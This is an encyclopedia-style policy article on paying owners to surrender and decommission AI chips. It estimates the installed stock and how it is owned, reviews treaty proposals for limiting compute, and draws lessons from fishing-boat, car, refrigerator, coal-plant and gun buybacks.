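# Compensated buybacks and decommissioning of installed AI hardware

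## What AI hardware is installed, and who has proposed paying owners to give it up?

In a compensated buyback of AI hardware, a government pays the owners of AI chips to surrender them, in order to reduce the computing power used for AI. Surrender may be voluntary or required by law. Decommissioning then puts the equipment permanently out of use, either by destroying it or by disabling it in a way that outsiders can verify.

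No government has run a buyback programme for AI chips. Governments have paid citizens to hand in guns, fishing-boat owners to scrap their vessels and power companies to close coal plants. Some have also banned cryptocurrency mining, which, like AI, runs on racks of specialised chips. Proposals for AI buybacks appear mostly as minor provisions in plans for international control of AI, and many people reject those plans altogether.

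### How a buyback differs from its neighbours

People sometimes use "buyback" loosely for several other policies that push equipment out of use. The policies differ in who decides, who pays and where the equipment ends up.

| Instrument | Can the owner refuse? | What the owner receives | What happens to the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary buyback | Yes | A payment | The government destroys, disables or stores it |
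| Compulsory buyback | No | A payment | The government destroys, disables or stores it |
| Confiscation | No | Nothing | The government takes it |
| Ban without payment | No | Nothing | The owner keeps it but may not use it there |
| Tax on holding or use | The owner may pay and carry on | A bill | It stays in use wherever it earns more than the tax |
| Dealer's trade-in | Yes | Credit towards a newer machine | The dealer resells or recycles it |

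A ban without payment leaves the equipment with its owner, who then has a strong incentive to sell it to someone outside the ban's reach. Confiscation and compulsory buybacks both prevent this by taking the equipment, and differ only in that a buyback pays the owner. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, so a compulsory scheme there would probably have to include payment even if its designers preferred otherwise. A dealer's trade-in resembles a buyback but usually increases the computing power in use, because the customer gets a faster machine and the old one often goes to a second owner.

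### Accelerators, and how to count them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does the simple arithmetic of AI, mostly multiplication and addition, by running a very large number of calculations at once. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips (which descend from graphics processors, or GPUs), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of them.

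Developers need thousands of chips at a time to train a large model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the short number format now common in AI. At that speed, one H100 would need some 80 years to train the model. Ten thousand would need about three days, and longer in practice, because no training run keeps its chips at peak speed. A large model is also too big for one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece and exchanges results with the others over fast links. Developers therefore keep the chips together in data centres, where ten thousand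 in one building are more useful for training than the same number spread over a hundred towns.

Chips differ so much in speed that the number installed is a poor measure of capacity. Epoch AI's open database *AI Chip Sales* converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, multiplying the number of chips by the ratio of each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations to the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In the conversions behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Nvidia's 2020 A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100, and its H20, designed to comply with American export controls on China, counts as about 0.15.

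By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips, with a combined capacity of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The two figures match by coincidence, because many chips weaker than an H100 offset the stronger new ones. The totals will diverge as newer generations take over.

Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy because it rests on paper specifications. It is weakest for inference, the running of a finished model, where the bottleneck is often memory or communication between chips rather than arithmetic speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an index that also accounts for both. In a November 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Li estimated that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks with tools, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown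 2.6-fold. A government that bought a tenth of the world's H100-equivalents might therefore remove noticeably more or less than a tenth of the world's capacity to run AI models, depending on which chips it bought.

### How much there is, and how fast it grows

The installed base is the stock of accelerators that exist and are usable at a given date. Sales overstate it, because chips spend time in warehouses, server factories and half-finished data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The lag is uncertain. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported about three months between delivery and first revenue in May 2025 and "within weeks" by late that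 year, but the lag from sale to operation may be longer, because Nvidia and other sellers may book a sale before the cloud company has the hardware.

Epoch AI's totals also leave out smaller chip designers, covering only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and they include chips that owners have retired. Including retired chips has a limited effect, because the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if no chip ever wore out. Most of the estimates have a 90% interval spanning a factor of about two.

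That last point follows from the growth rate. Total capacity has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and tripled in 2025. Sales have grown somewhat more slowly. Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the rate had been roughly sixfold in 2023. They add that hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

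In May 2026 Epoch AI expected spending trends to increase capacity two- to threefold over the year. If sales follow that trend, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would grow to roughly 40 to 60 million by the end of 2026. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to a November entry on Epoch AI's chip page. That is a tenth of what all five designers combined had sold by the end of 2025.

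### Who owns it, and where it is

Ownership of AI hardware has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the total, with its own TPUs making up nearly 4 million of those. Meta had about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling. All of these figures count chips sold, whether or not they were running, and the Chinese figure omits smuggled chips.

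Owners and users of AI hardware are often different companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably to more than a million, and both rented nearly all of this capacity from cloud companies. The five AI developers with the most computing power, including the laboratories inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of all the capacity in operation. Much of the rest runs other software, such as the recommender systems that choose what appears in social media feeds. A general buyback of accelerators would therefore include a lot of hardware unrelated to the most advanced models.

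Ownership can also be complicated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that some large data centres belong jointly to a technology company and outside investors, and that companies pledge clusters as collateral for loans. To buy such chips, a government would have to negotiate with a tenant who has a contract, a lender who has a claim and perhaps several part-owners.

In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers used customs records and domestic production figures to estimate that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share by location is about twice its share by ownership, but the two estimates use different methods and cover different periods, and American companies also build data centres abroad. China's best sites remain small by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in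 Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the estimated capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

### The case for locating or limiting the chips

People who want governments to control this stock are mostly motivated by fear of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues cite a late-2025 petition, signed by tens of thousands of people, to ban building it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Advocates focus on chips because they are the easiest ingredient of AI to control. Algorithms are ideas and training data can be copied, but frontier AI also needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a very narrow supply chain and use a conspicuous amount of electricity.

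Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, have turned that reasoning into a full draft treaty, published in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the advance towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving today's AI available. Scher and colleagues think both countries have to take part. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain perhaps a couple of years.

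The draft has two sets of limits. One concerns training runs:

- above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and authorities monitor the run;
- below 10²², nobody needs permission.

The upper threshold is strict, because companies have already released several models that took four or five times as much, including gpt-oss-120B and the Chinese DeepSeek-R1.

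Under the other limit, which concerns hardware, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s at peak speed would take just under four days to perform 10²² operations and about a year to perform 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of the maximum legal size could therefore break the monitoring rule in a week, but would need a year or more of uninterrupted work to reach the prohibited zone. The limit would weaken as chips get faster, and several such clusters could share a job, though slow connections between them would delay it.

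Enforcing the limit requires finding existing chips, which Scher and colleagues propose to do by combining sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. Once chips are in a monitored facility, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access and would check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later do some of that work.

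Appendix D covers finding existing chips and bringing them under monitoring. Under its heading "Storage and Compensation Programs", governments may buy chips outright, and may also buy broken ones to certify their destruction. On paper, a chip that its owner reports as broken and discarded looks the same as one the owner has hidden, so paying for broken chips gives owners a reason to hand them over.

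These purchases are meant to help with the search rather than to shrink the stock. The plan relies mainly on monitored consolidation, in which chips move into supervised data centres while their owners keep title and may go on using them for permitted work. Most of the installed base would keep running. The purchases would take less public money than a full buyback, and they would apply mainly to holders outside the big data centres, which leaves open whether payment suits large clusters.

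A more recent proposal, Plan A, goes less far on hardware. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in Berkeley, published this roadmap in July 2026. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would jointly track 98.5% of chips through audited locations called "whitesites". The technology to verify compliance without trust would take one to two years to develop, and the plan assumes that untrackable computing power will not be feasible for about ten years. AI would scale up rapidly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, developers would pause at models on the level of a human genius, research how to keep them aligned with human intentions, and then deploy millions of them.

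A schedule like that needs more chips over time, and the summary includes no plan to retire any. If the 98.5% tracking target refers to capacity, the untracked 1.5% of what companies had bought by the end of 2025 comes to about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is the size of Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent whole from xAI in 2026. Scattered chips are far less useful than a single cluster, so the comparison overstates what a cheat could do with them, but it gives an idea of how complete the tracking would have to be.

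### The case against

Many people in security policy see installed AI hardware as a national asset and want more of it. In *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), Janet Egan, a former Australian official now at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argues for strengthening American leadership in AI through partnerships with other countries. On this view, a country that ran a buyback would come close to deliberately weakening itself. The United States has 72% of capacity and China has 10%, so if an American programme removed half of the American share and China removed nothing, the American lead would fall from about seven to one to less than four to one.

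Advocates of a treaty can accept that arithmetic, because they do not propose that America act alone. The dispute is then over whether China would keep its side. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, doubts that it would. Responding to a 2025 Chinese action plan that called for international cooperation on AI development and regulation, the institute concludes that such regulation would do little to moderate the rivalry and is "more likely to disadvantage the United States disproportionately". It cites China's record on trade agreements, arguing that China accepts the benefits and uses national power to block enforcement against itself, while gaining access to markets where governments enforce treaties as law.

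Scher and colleagues designed their draft for parties who do not trust each other. Each power would use its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance, and inspectors would work on site with the chips. This should address the worry that cheating would go unseen, at least for large data centres. But the institute's complaint is about what happens after someone catches China cheating, and the draft deals with that less well. Its remedies are sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project, which is a grave step to take against a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI capabilities, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept this because they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as intolerable.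 A reader who puts the chance far lower will find the agreement hard to justify.

The other main objection is about liberty, because a government that knows where every powerful chip is and what it is computing could use that surveillance for other ends. MIRI's draft acknowledges "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though MIRI judges the risk smaller than on the present course. The hardware rules alone would affect few private people, since 16 H100s is far more than anyone keeps at home. The research rules are more intrusive and threaten freedom of inquiry more than a register of data centres would, because they would outlaw some work on algorithms and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

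Scott Alexander, who had earlier co-written an AI scenario for the AI Futures Project, replies to the liberty objection in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In his view, ordinary computers can stay outside the rules because a state that wanted to build a secret project out of them would have to enlist 5 to 10% of all the computers in the world, and could not do that unnoticed. The reply holds for the present stock of consumer machines but, according to Plan A, might not hold for long. If production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, Plan A suggests considering a cap-and-trade system, in which a fixed number of tradable permits limits the total, a redesign of consumer chips to prevent AI training, or both, which would extend the rules to home computers.

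## When does paying for surrendered equipment reduce the total in use?

People who argue that a buyback would weaken the country running it assume that it would leave fewer chips in use. That depends on which machines owners hand over and what they do afterwards. Nobody has evidence on this for AI chips, but economists have studied it for old cars, refrigerators, farmland and fishing boats.

### Which machines owners hand over

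An owner will sell only if the offer meets their reservation price, the lowest payment they would accept for the machine. In *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, a survey of schemes that paid fishermen to retire boats, Groves and Squires describe a model of how owners set this price. The owner estimates the profit the boat would earn over the rest of its life, discounted to today's value, then adds the cost of scrapping it and subtracts what the scrap would fetch. If there is a second-hand market, owners also compare the offer with the resale price, as French boat owners did.

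Old machines earn less and have fewer years left, so their owners will usually accept a lower price. Suppose a company would accept no less than $4,000 for an old chip and $30,000 for a new one. If the government offers $20,000 for either, it gets the old chip, pays $16,000 more than it needed to, and leaves the more useful chip running.

Owners know more than the buyer about their equipment and surrender the least valuable first, a problem called adverse selection. Groves and Squires report that the fishing boats sold in several buybacks were older, less productive and more in need of repair, and that many of the owners were close to retiring. The payments brought forward exits that would have happened anyway. A low offer makes the problem worse, because only the owners of the worst boats accept it.

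Cars show the same pattern. In 2009 the American "Cash for Clunkers" programme paid car buyers $3,500 to $4,500 to scrap an old vehicle and buy a more efficient one. Linn (2020), in *How Targeted Vehicle Scrappage Subsidies Can Reduce Pollution Effectively*, points out that cars are driven relatively little in their last years, and that many of the 700,000 scrapped cars would probably have been scrapped within a few years anyway. He modelled a flat payment of $500 for any vehicle more than ten years old and estimated that it would cost the government about $610 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. In his model, basing the payment on the vehicle's likely future emissions, judged from its model, age and odometer reading, cut the cost to about $300. Sandler, in *Clunkers or Junkers?* (2012), used smog-inspection records to study a long-running Californian scheme and found that adverse selection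 persisted and value for money steadily declined.

A government could base payments on a chip's record of use, the closest equivalent to a car's odometer reading. It would also have to choose the unit it pays for. If it paid a flat price per chip, owners would surrender weak models such as the A100 first. Paying per H100-equivalent would fix that, but the measure leaves out memory, so owners would first offer chips whose rated speed overstates their real performance. Groves and Squires describe a similar problem with paying for fishing boats by tonnage, where inefficient owners get the same money as efficient ones but give up less profit. Groves and Squires suggest that revenue or catch is a better guide.

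### Counting what a programme removes

Additionality is the share of the surrendered equipment that would have stayed in use without the payment. It can be low. The US Conservation Reserve Program pays landowners $1.6 to $1.8 billion a year to take cropland out of production on ten-year contracts, which it awards by auction. Aspelund and Russo (2024), in *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, used satellite data to compare the land of bidders who narrowly won a contract with that of bidders who narrowly lost. They found that three quarters of the narrow winners would have conserved the land anyway.

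Additionality alone does not settle how much a scheme removes, because owners may buy new equipment and old equipment may come back into use. Net removal, N, takes these into account:

N = G(1 − d − r − l) − h

- G is the capacity that owners surrender, in H100-equivalents.
- d is the share of G that was due for retirement anyway, so additionality is 1 − d.
- r is the replacement capacity that owners buy because of the scheme, as a share of G.
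- l is leakage, the share of G that returns to use in another place or in other hands.
- h is the extra capacity that owners bought because they expected the scheme, and then kept.

Because r measures capacity, not the number of chips, it can be large even if few owners buy again. Someone who surrenders an A100 and buys an H100 because of the scheme has bought more than three times the capacity they gave up.

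The same equipment can also count under more than one term. Australia bought unused licences in its South East Trawl Fishery, and according to Groves and Squires the sellers evidently invested the money in their working boats. Retiring the licences may have limited later growth in fishing, but it did not reduce fishing at the time, and the money added capacity. Net removal can therefore be negative.

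American electricity companies already do a version of this calculation when they pay households to hand in old refrigerators. Keeling and Bruchs (2017), in *Refrigerator Recycling Evaluation Protocol*, set out the method for the US Department of Energy. Evaluators first estimate what would have happened to each refrigerator without the scheme. In the protocol's worked example, households would have kept 30% of them, had 20% destroyed and passed 50% on to someone else. Evaluators then estimate what the would-be recipients did instead. Without better evidence, they assume that half went without and half found another refrigerator. So of every 100 refrigerators collected in the example, 20 would have been destroyed anyway, 25 are replaced by others, and 55 are a real reduction. In the formula, d is 0.2 and r is 0.25.

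The protocol does not estimate how many households bought a new refrigerator because of the programme. In surveys, people would say that the programme had prompted the purchase, then explain that they had wanted a bigger or more dependable model. Keeling and Bruchs could leave this out because they judged the effect small, but it can be large with fishing boats. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2000 that a $24.4 million buyback in New England had removed 79 vessels, but that 62 others had then become active and replaced up to two thirds of the purchased capacity.

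Nobody knows these values for AI chips, so the following example is invented. Owners surrender 1,000,000 H100-equivalents at $20,000 each; d is 0.4, r is 0.3, l is 0.1 and h is 100,000. Then

N = 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.1) − 100,000 = 100,000

The government has spent $20 billion, or $20,000 for each unit surrendered, but the total in use has fallen by a tenth of the number collected. Each unit of that reduction therefore cost $200,000. The table shows the effect of changing one term while the others stay the same.

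| Term changed | N if the term is halved | Cost per unit removed | N if the term is half as large again | Cost per unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (0.4) | 300,000 | $67,000 | −100,000 | Nothing removed |
| r (0.3) | 250,000 | $80,000 | −50,000 | Nothing removed |
| l (0.1) | 150,000 | $133,000 | 50,000 | $400,000 |
| h (100,000) | 150,000 | $133,000 | 50,000 | $400,000 |

Retirement that would have happened anyway, d, has the largest effect in this example only because it has the largest value. A change of 0.1 in d, r or l moves N by 100,000, which is enough to double it or reduce it to zero. Evaluators would struggle to measure d that precisely, because owners have every reason to say that their chips had years of work left, so a government could spend $20 billion on a scheme like this and never learn whether it had reduced the number of chips in use.

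### Where the money goes

Most of the $20 billion in the example would end up with chip owners. Economists call a payment a transfer when it moves money from one group to another without making society better off. Weninger and McConnell (2000), in *Buyback Programs in Commercial Fisheries*, asked how much of a boat buyback is a transfer and how much is a real gain. They modelled a fishery in which regulators cap the total catch and each owner decides how much to invest, taking the others' investment as given. Whether society gains depends on whether and how quickly the remaining owners can replace the capacity bought out, and on how far investment is irreversible, meaning that owners cannot recover the money they put into a boat. They conclude that the net gain is likely to be positive only under exceptional technological and financial conditions.

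Their test is stricter than the one a supporter of AI limits would apply. In a fishery with a fixed catch, removing boats mainly saves money, because the remaining boats can land the same fish at lower cost. A chip buyback would aim to reduce computing itself, and its supporters might think a smaller stock worth a very high price. But the companies that own most AI chips are rich and already buy new ones every quarter, so r would probably be high unless some other rule limited their purchases. Groves and Squires similarly treat limited access as the minimum condition for a fishing buyback, because without it, better profits for the remaining boats attract new entrants and more investment.

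### Smaller than it would have been, or smaller than today

If N is positive, the stock is smaller than it would have been without the scheme, but not necessarily smaller than it was when the scheme began. Suppose that without the scheme, owners would have added capacity A and retired capacity R over the same period. The stock falls below its starting level only if N is greater than A − R.

In the invented example, N is 100,000. If the growth trend described earlier continued, owners would add at least 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the scheme would pass the first test and fail the second by a factor of about 200.

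The two tests are nearly the same in industries that have stopped growing, so precedents from those industries are easy to misread. In a fishery closed to new boats, A − R may be about zero or negative, and a useless scheme can look successful because the fleet was shrinking anyway. In a fast-growing industry, a scheme can fully meet its target and the stock can still reach a record high. Keeling and Bruchs deliberately apply the first test because they think a recycling programme is meant to limit the number of old refrigerators that stay plugged in, and that people will keep buying new ones regardless.

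The answer also depends on when the stock is measured. *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus* (Mian and Sufi, 2012) found that Cash for Clunkers produced 370,000 extra car purchases in July and August 2009. Over the next ten months, the places with the most eligible cars bought fewer than other places, which offset most of the increase. The effect of scrapping also fades. In Linn's model, a subsidy offered only in 2020 has no further effect after 2035, because by then all the extra cars it removed would have been scrapped anyway. If a surrendered chip had three useful years left, its removal reduces the stock for only those three years, so d rises towards 1 as the date of comparison moves later. A buyback without limits on new purchases can therefore delay growth in the stock but cannot hold it down permanently.

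### Four ways to set the price

A flat price is quick and easy to explain, but it attracts the least valuable equipment and overpays every owner who would have accepted less. It is also hard to set correctly. Taiwan's offers for offshore fishing boats may have been too low at first, and the government raised them in later rounds. Owners who expect increases can profit by waiting.

In a reverse auction, owners name their own prices and the government accepts the cheapest offers until the budget runs out. This reduces overpayment, but it does not reduce d and may raise it, because the owners who ask least are often the ones who were going to stop anyway. Aspelund and Russo found that farmers' lower bids went with lower additionality. They estimated that an auction designed to find the cheapest sellers, but which ignored additionality, would do worse than the existing one. Changing the programme's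 scoring of bids to favour owners whose behaviour the contract would probably change closed 41% of the gap between the existing auction and the best possible choice of winners.

Two auctions show that the way bids are scored can overcome a buyback's tendency to attract old equipment. A 2003 buyback of Pacific groundfish trawlers ranked bids by the boat's past revenue per dollar requested. According to Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico (2026), in *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs?*, it accepted 91 of 108 bidders, retiring about a third of the active trawl fleet and 40% of the previous year's trawl revenue. The boats it bought were therefore somewhat more productive than average. Germany's first auction to close coal plants produced an even stronger shift away from old equipment, as new and recently refurbished plants won while older, dirtier ones stayed open. *Modern coal plants are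 top of the list*, a note by the consultancy Frontier Economics, attributes this to the auction's design. The average award was about €66,000 per megawatt, well under the ceiling of €165,000.

Srivastav and Zaehringer (2024), in *The economics of coal phaseouts*, prefer auctions to negotiated settlements for closing coal plants, because in a negotiation the owner knows the true cost of closing and the government does not. But Srivastav warns in INET Oxford's *Coal phase out auctions* that owners may collude in very concentrated markets, where other policies suit better. Five hyperscalers hold most AI chips, so an auction among the largest owners might have too few bidders to reveal the lowest prices they would accept. Negotiation would probably cost more per chip, but it would let a government specify which clusters it wanted and so avoid paying for machines that were already about to be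 retired.

Compulsory surrender with payment takes that choice away from owners. If the law covers a whole class of chips, d is the average for the class, which would be fairly low in a stock made up mostly of recent shipments. The risk is that the state takes chips that are worth more to their owners than to the public. *Eminent Domain versus Government Purchase of Land* (Shavell, 2010) compares taking land with buying it when the government does not know how much owners value it. Buying has the advantage that the government gets the land only if its offer exceeds the owner's valuation, but it works badly when the government needs land that belongs to many people, because any of them can refuse. Refusals are less of a problem for chips if the aim is only to remove a certain amount of capacity, since the government can buy from other owners instead, but they are a serious problem if the aim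 is to collect nearly all the chips.

Compulsion lowers d but also raises r. It takes machines that owners were using and still need, so they have a stronger reason to replace them, which offsets some of the gain from the lower d. Fishing offers little evidence about this effect, because almost all boat buybacks have been voluntary. Japan's scheme for longline boats gave the authorities the power to compel owners if too few volunteered, but they never had to use it.

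## How many guns did gun buybacks remove, and did they stay removed?

Several governments have banned gun models that people already owned and then paid for the guns. Australia did this in 1996 and New Zealand in 2019, and Canada has been trying since 2020. American cities have run many smaller, voluntary buybacks.

Police usually know how many guns people handed in, which is G in the formula above, but they often do not know how many of the banned guns existed beforehand or how many new ones people bought afterwards.

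### Australia, 1996–97

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Two weeks later, the federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles and self-loading and pump-action shotguns, to license owners and register guns under uniform rules, and to buy the banned weapons. An expert committee drew up a single price list, based on market value, so that owners could not shop around among the states (Reuter and Mouzos 2003, *Australia*). Owners had 12 months to sell their banned guns. After that, keeping one was a serious crime, according to an essay in GunPolicy.org's literature library.

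The government raised about A$500 million for the scheme through a one-off increase in the national health levy. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), owners surrendered about 640,000 guns and received about A$304 million, or roughly A$475 per gun. Running the scheme cost the states another A$57 million, equal to nearly a fifth of the compensation. Late claims added to the cost, and by August 2001 the official totals were 659,940 guns and A$360 million.

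Owners also handed in unexpected items, including weapons already illegal before 1996 and large quantities of spare parts. A federal office told the states that it would reimburse them for the illegal weapons too, although the law did not allow it. The audit office estimated that at least A$7.5 million went on items outside the scheme. One payment of about A$460,000 in the Northern Territory was for 22 aircraft cannon from the Second World War. Parliament later had to amend the law.

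The first version of Queensland's new law let owners take "inoperable" guns off the register. Two dealers sold a substantial number of these guns, and people in other states, where the guns had no registration record, put them back together. This counts as leakage in the formula, and it happened because the state accepted a form of disabling that buyers could reverse.

Little is known about which guns people handed in, because only Victoria published a breakdown by type. Nearly half of the 207,000 guns collected there were rimfire rifles, which are relatively low-powered, and almost all the rest were shotguns. Only 204 were automatic weapons.

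### New Zealand and Canada

After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, New Zealand's Parliament banned most semi-automatic guns, and police paid owners 95%, 70% or 25% of a listed price, depending on the gun's condition. The Auditor-General, who checks public spending for Parliament, reviewed the scheme in 2020. According to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police* (2020), owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns by February 2020. Police expected to pay about NZ$120 million in compensation, less than the NZ$150 million budgeted, but their estimate of administration costs rose from NZ$18 million to as much as NZ$35 million. At that upper estimate, the total comes to about NZ$2,500 a gun, more than a fifth of it for administration.

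Canada's programme has run longer and is still unfinished. Bronskill (2026), in *CP NewsAlert*, reports that the federal government has outlawed about 2,500 types of firearm since May 2020, including the AR-15 rifle. An amnesty protected owners from prosecution until 30 October 2026, the deadline for disposing of their banned guns or deactivating them. In March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the first bans, and in June the government extended the amnesty.

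Canada's amnesty now runs until 90 days after the court rules, according to *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?* (Dhaliwal, 2026), an article in a conservative outlet. The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, confirmed on 27 October that the buyback was nearing its end. Owners can keep banned guns for now without penalty, but they do not know whether the government will still pay for them when the amnesty ends. Australian owners had a clearer choice because payment and legal protection ended together.

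Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) cites government records showing that owners surrendered fewer than half of the banned guns. The percentage depends on an estimate of how many there were, and Canada abolished its register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012. The cost so far is also unclear. Rebel News, which is hostile to the programme, describes in *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* a single entry for payments to individuals in a departmental disclosure. The entry does not give the period it covers. Rebel News also reports in *Ottawa won't say how many guns it collected in Waterloo "buyback"* that officials gave a collection target for that region but would not say how many guns they had collected.

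### City buybacks in the United States

American city buybacks usually run for a few weeks, pay a small fixed sum per gun, and promise anonymity, because people with illegal guns would otherwise stay away. Around 2000 the typical price was $50. A Pittsburgh group, Goods for Guns, gave gift certificates worth $50 for a handgun and $25 for a rifle or shotgun, and collected 7,184 guns in eight years.

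Reuter and Mouzos calculate that a buyback paying $50 per gun would collect 2,000 guns for $100,000. At the national average of 800 guns per 1,000 people, a city of 250,000 has about 200,000 guns, so the buyback would remove 1% of them. They also cite criminologist Gary Kleck's estimate that these programmes remove no more than 2%.

Because of adverse selection, the guns handed in are also a poor sample of the stock. Kennedy, Braga and Piehl found in a 1996 study, cited by Reuter and Mouzos, that they included hardly any of the pistols young offenders favoured and many guns that took unusual or obsolete ammunition.

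Repeated buybacks may even increase a city's demand for guns, because buyers know they can later sell a gun for a guaranteed minimum price. The economist Wallace Mullin has also made this point. Buybacks also give thieves a quick, safe way to sell stolen guns. Evaluators can't easily measure how much this matters, because sellers are promised anonymity and can't be followed up to see whether they bought another gun.

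### What share of the guns came in?

The table compares the number of guns surrendered with estimates of how many guns there were to surrender.

| Guns counted | Surrendered | Estimated number before the buyback | Share surrendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, newly banned types | about 640,000 | 0.8 to 1.6 million | 40% to 80% |
| Australia, all guns | about 640,000 | 3.2 to 11 million | 6% to 20% |
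| New Zealand, newly banned types | 61,332 | 55,000 to 240,000 | 26% to over 100% |
| City of 250,000 in the United States, all guns | 2,000 | 200,000 | 1% |

Australia published no national count of registered guns until 2001, so figures for the number owned before the buyback are estimates. Reuter and Mouzos could find no source for the highest, of up to 11 million. A gun-control group used 4.25 million, which built on an academic estimate about twenty years old. The usual figure of 3.2 million adds the surrendered guns to the roughly 2.5 million that a 1997 household survey suggested were left. The survey relied on people telling an interviewer about their guns at a time of strong public disapproval, and any guns they didn't mention make the buyback look more complete than it was.

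Even a gun register gives only a partial measure of how many banned guns a buyback removed. Victoria had a register before 1996, and about 220,000 of the guns on it fell under the new ban. Owners handed in about 210,000 banned guns, but a fifth of those had never been registered, so Reuter and Mouzos put the rate for registered guns at only about 70%. Nobody knows how many unregistered guns owners kept. In New South Wales, some came to light in 2001, more than three years after the buyback had ended, when the state held a four-month amnesty without payment. Owners handed in 5,772 guns and registered another 72,000.

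Tasmanian police estimated that owners there had surrendered 90% of the banned guns, but the share may have been only half in New South Wales and Queensland, where the shooters' lobby was stronger.

In 2019 New Zealand licensed gun owners but did not register most guns, so police had no count of the semi-automatics the government was about to ban. *A-G Report Says No Evidence To Back Up Safety Claims*, a gun owners' lobby press release on Scoop, cites the Auditor-General's range of 55,000 to 240,000. Owners surrendered more than 55,000, so the true number must have been above the bottom of that range. In its press release *Gun buyback scheme not worth the money spent*, the opposition National Party blamed the police for not reconciling their records of imported guns with those of customs officers, who recorded them differently.

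According to the NZ Herald, the Auditor-General found it too difficult to judge the scheme's effectiveness without knowing how many banned guns remained. Newstalk ZB's *Auditor General report shows gun buyback admin costs nearly double estimate* reports that the Auditor-General told police to find out the level of compliance. New Zealand opened a national firearms register in 2023, but it cannot show how many banned guns people held in 2019.

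### Surrenders compared with the fall in the stock

Counts of licensed guns before and after a buyback allow a direct estimate of net removal. Britain banned most handguns after a school shooting at Dunblane in 1996, and owners handed in more than 162,000 of them for about £90 million in compensation. But over one year, the number of guns held on firearms certificates fell by only 109,000, from 414,000 to 305,000. Reuter and Mouzos, who report both figures, do not explain the gap. Some owners may have bought other guns, some of the surrendered guns may never have been on a certificate, and police may have made the second count before the last guns came in.

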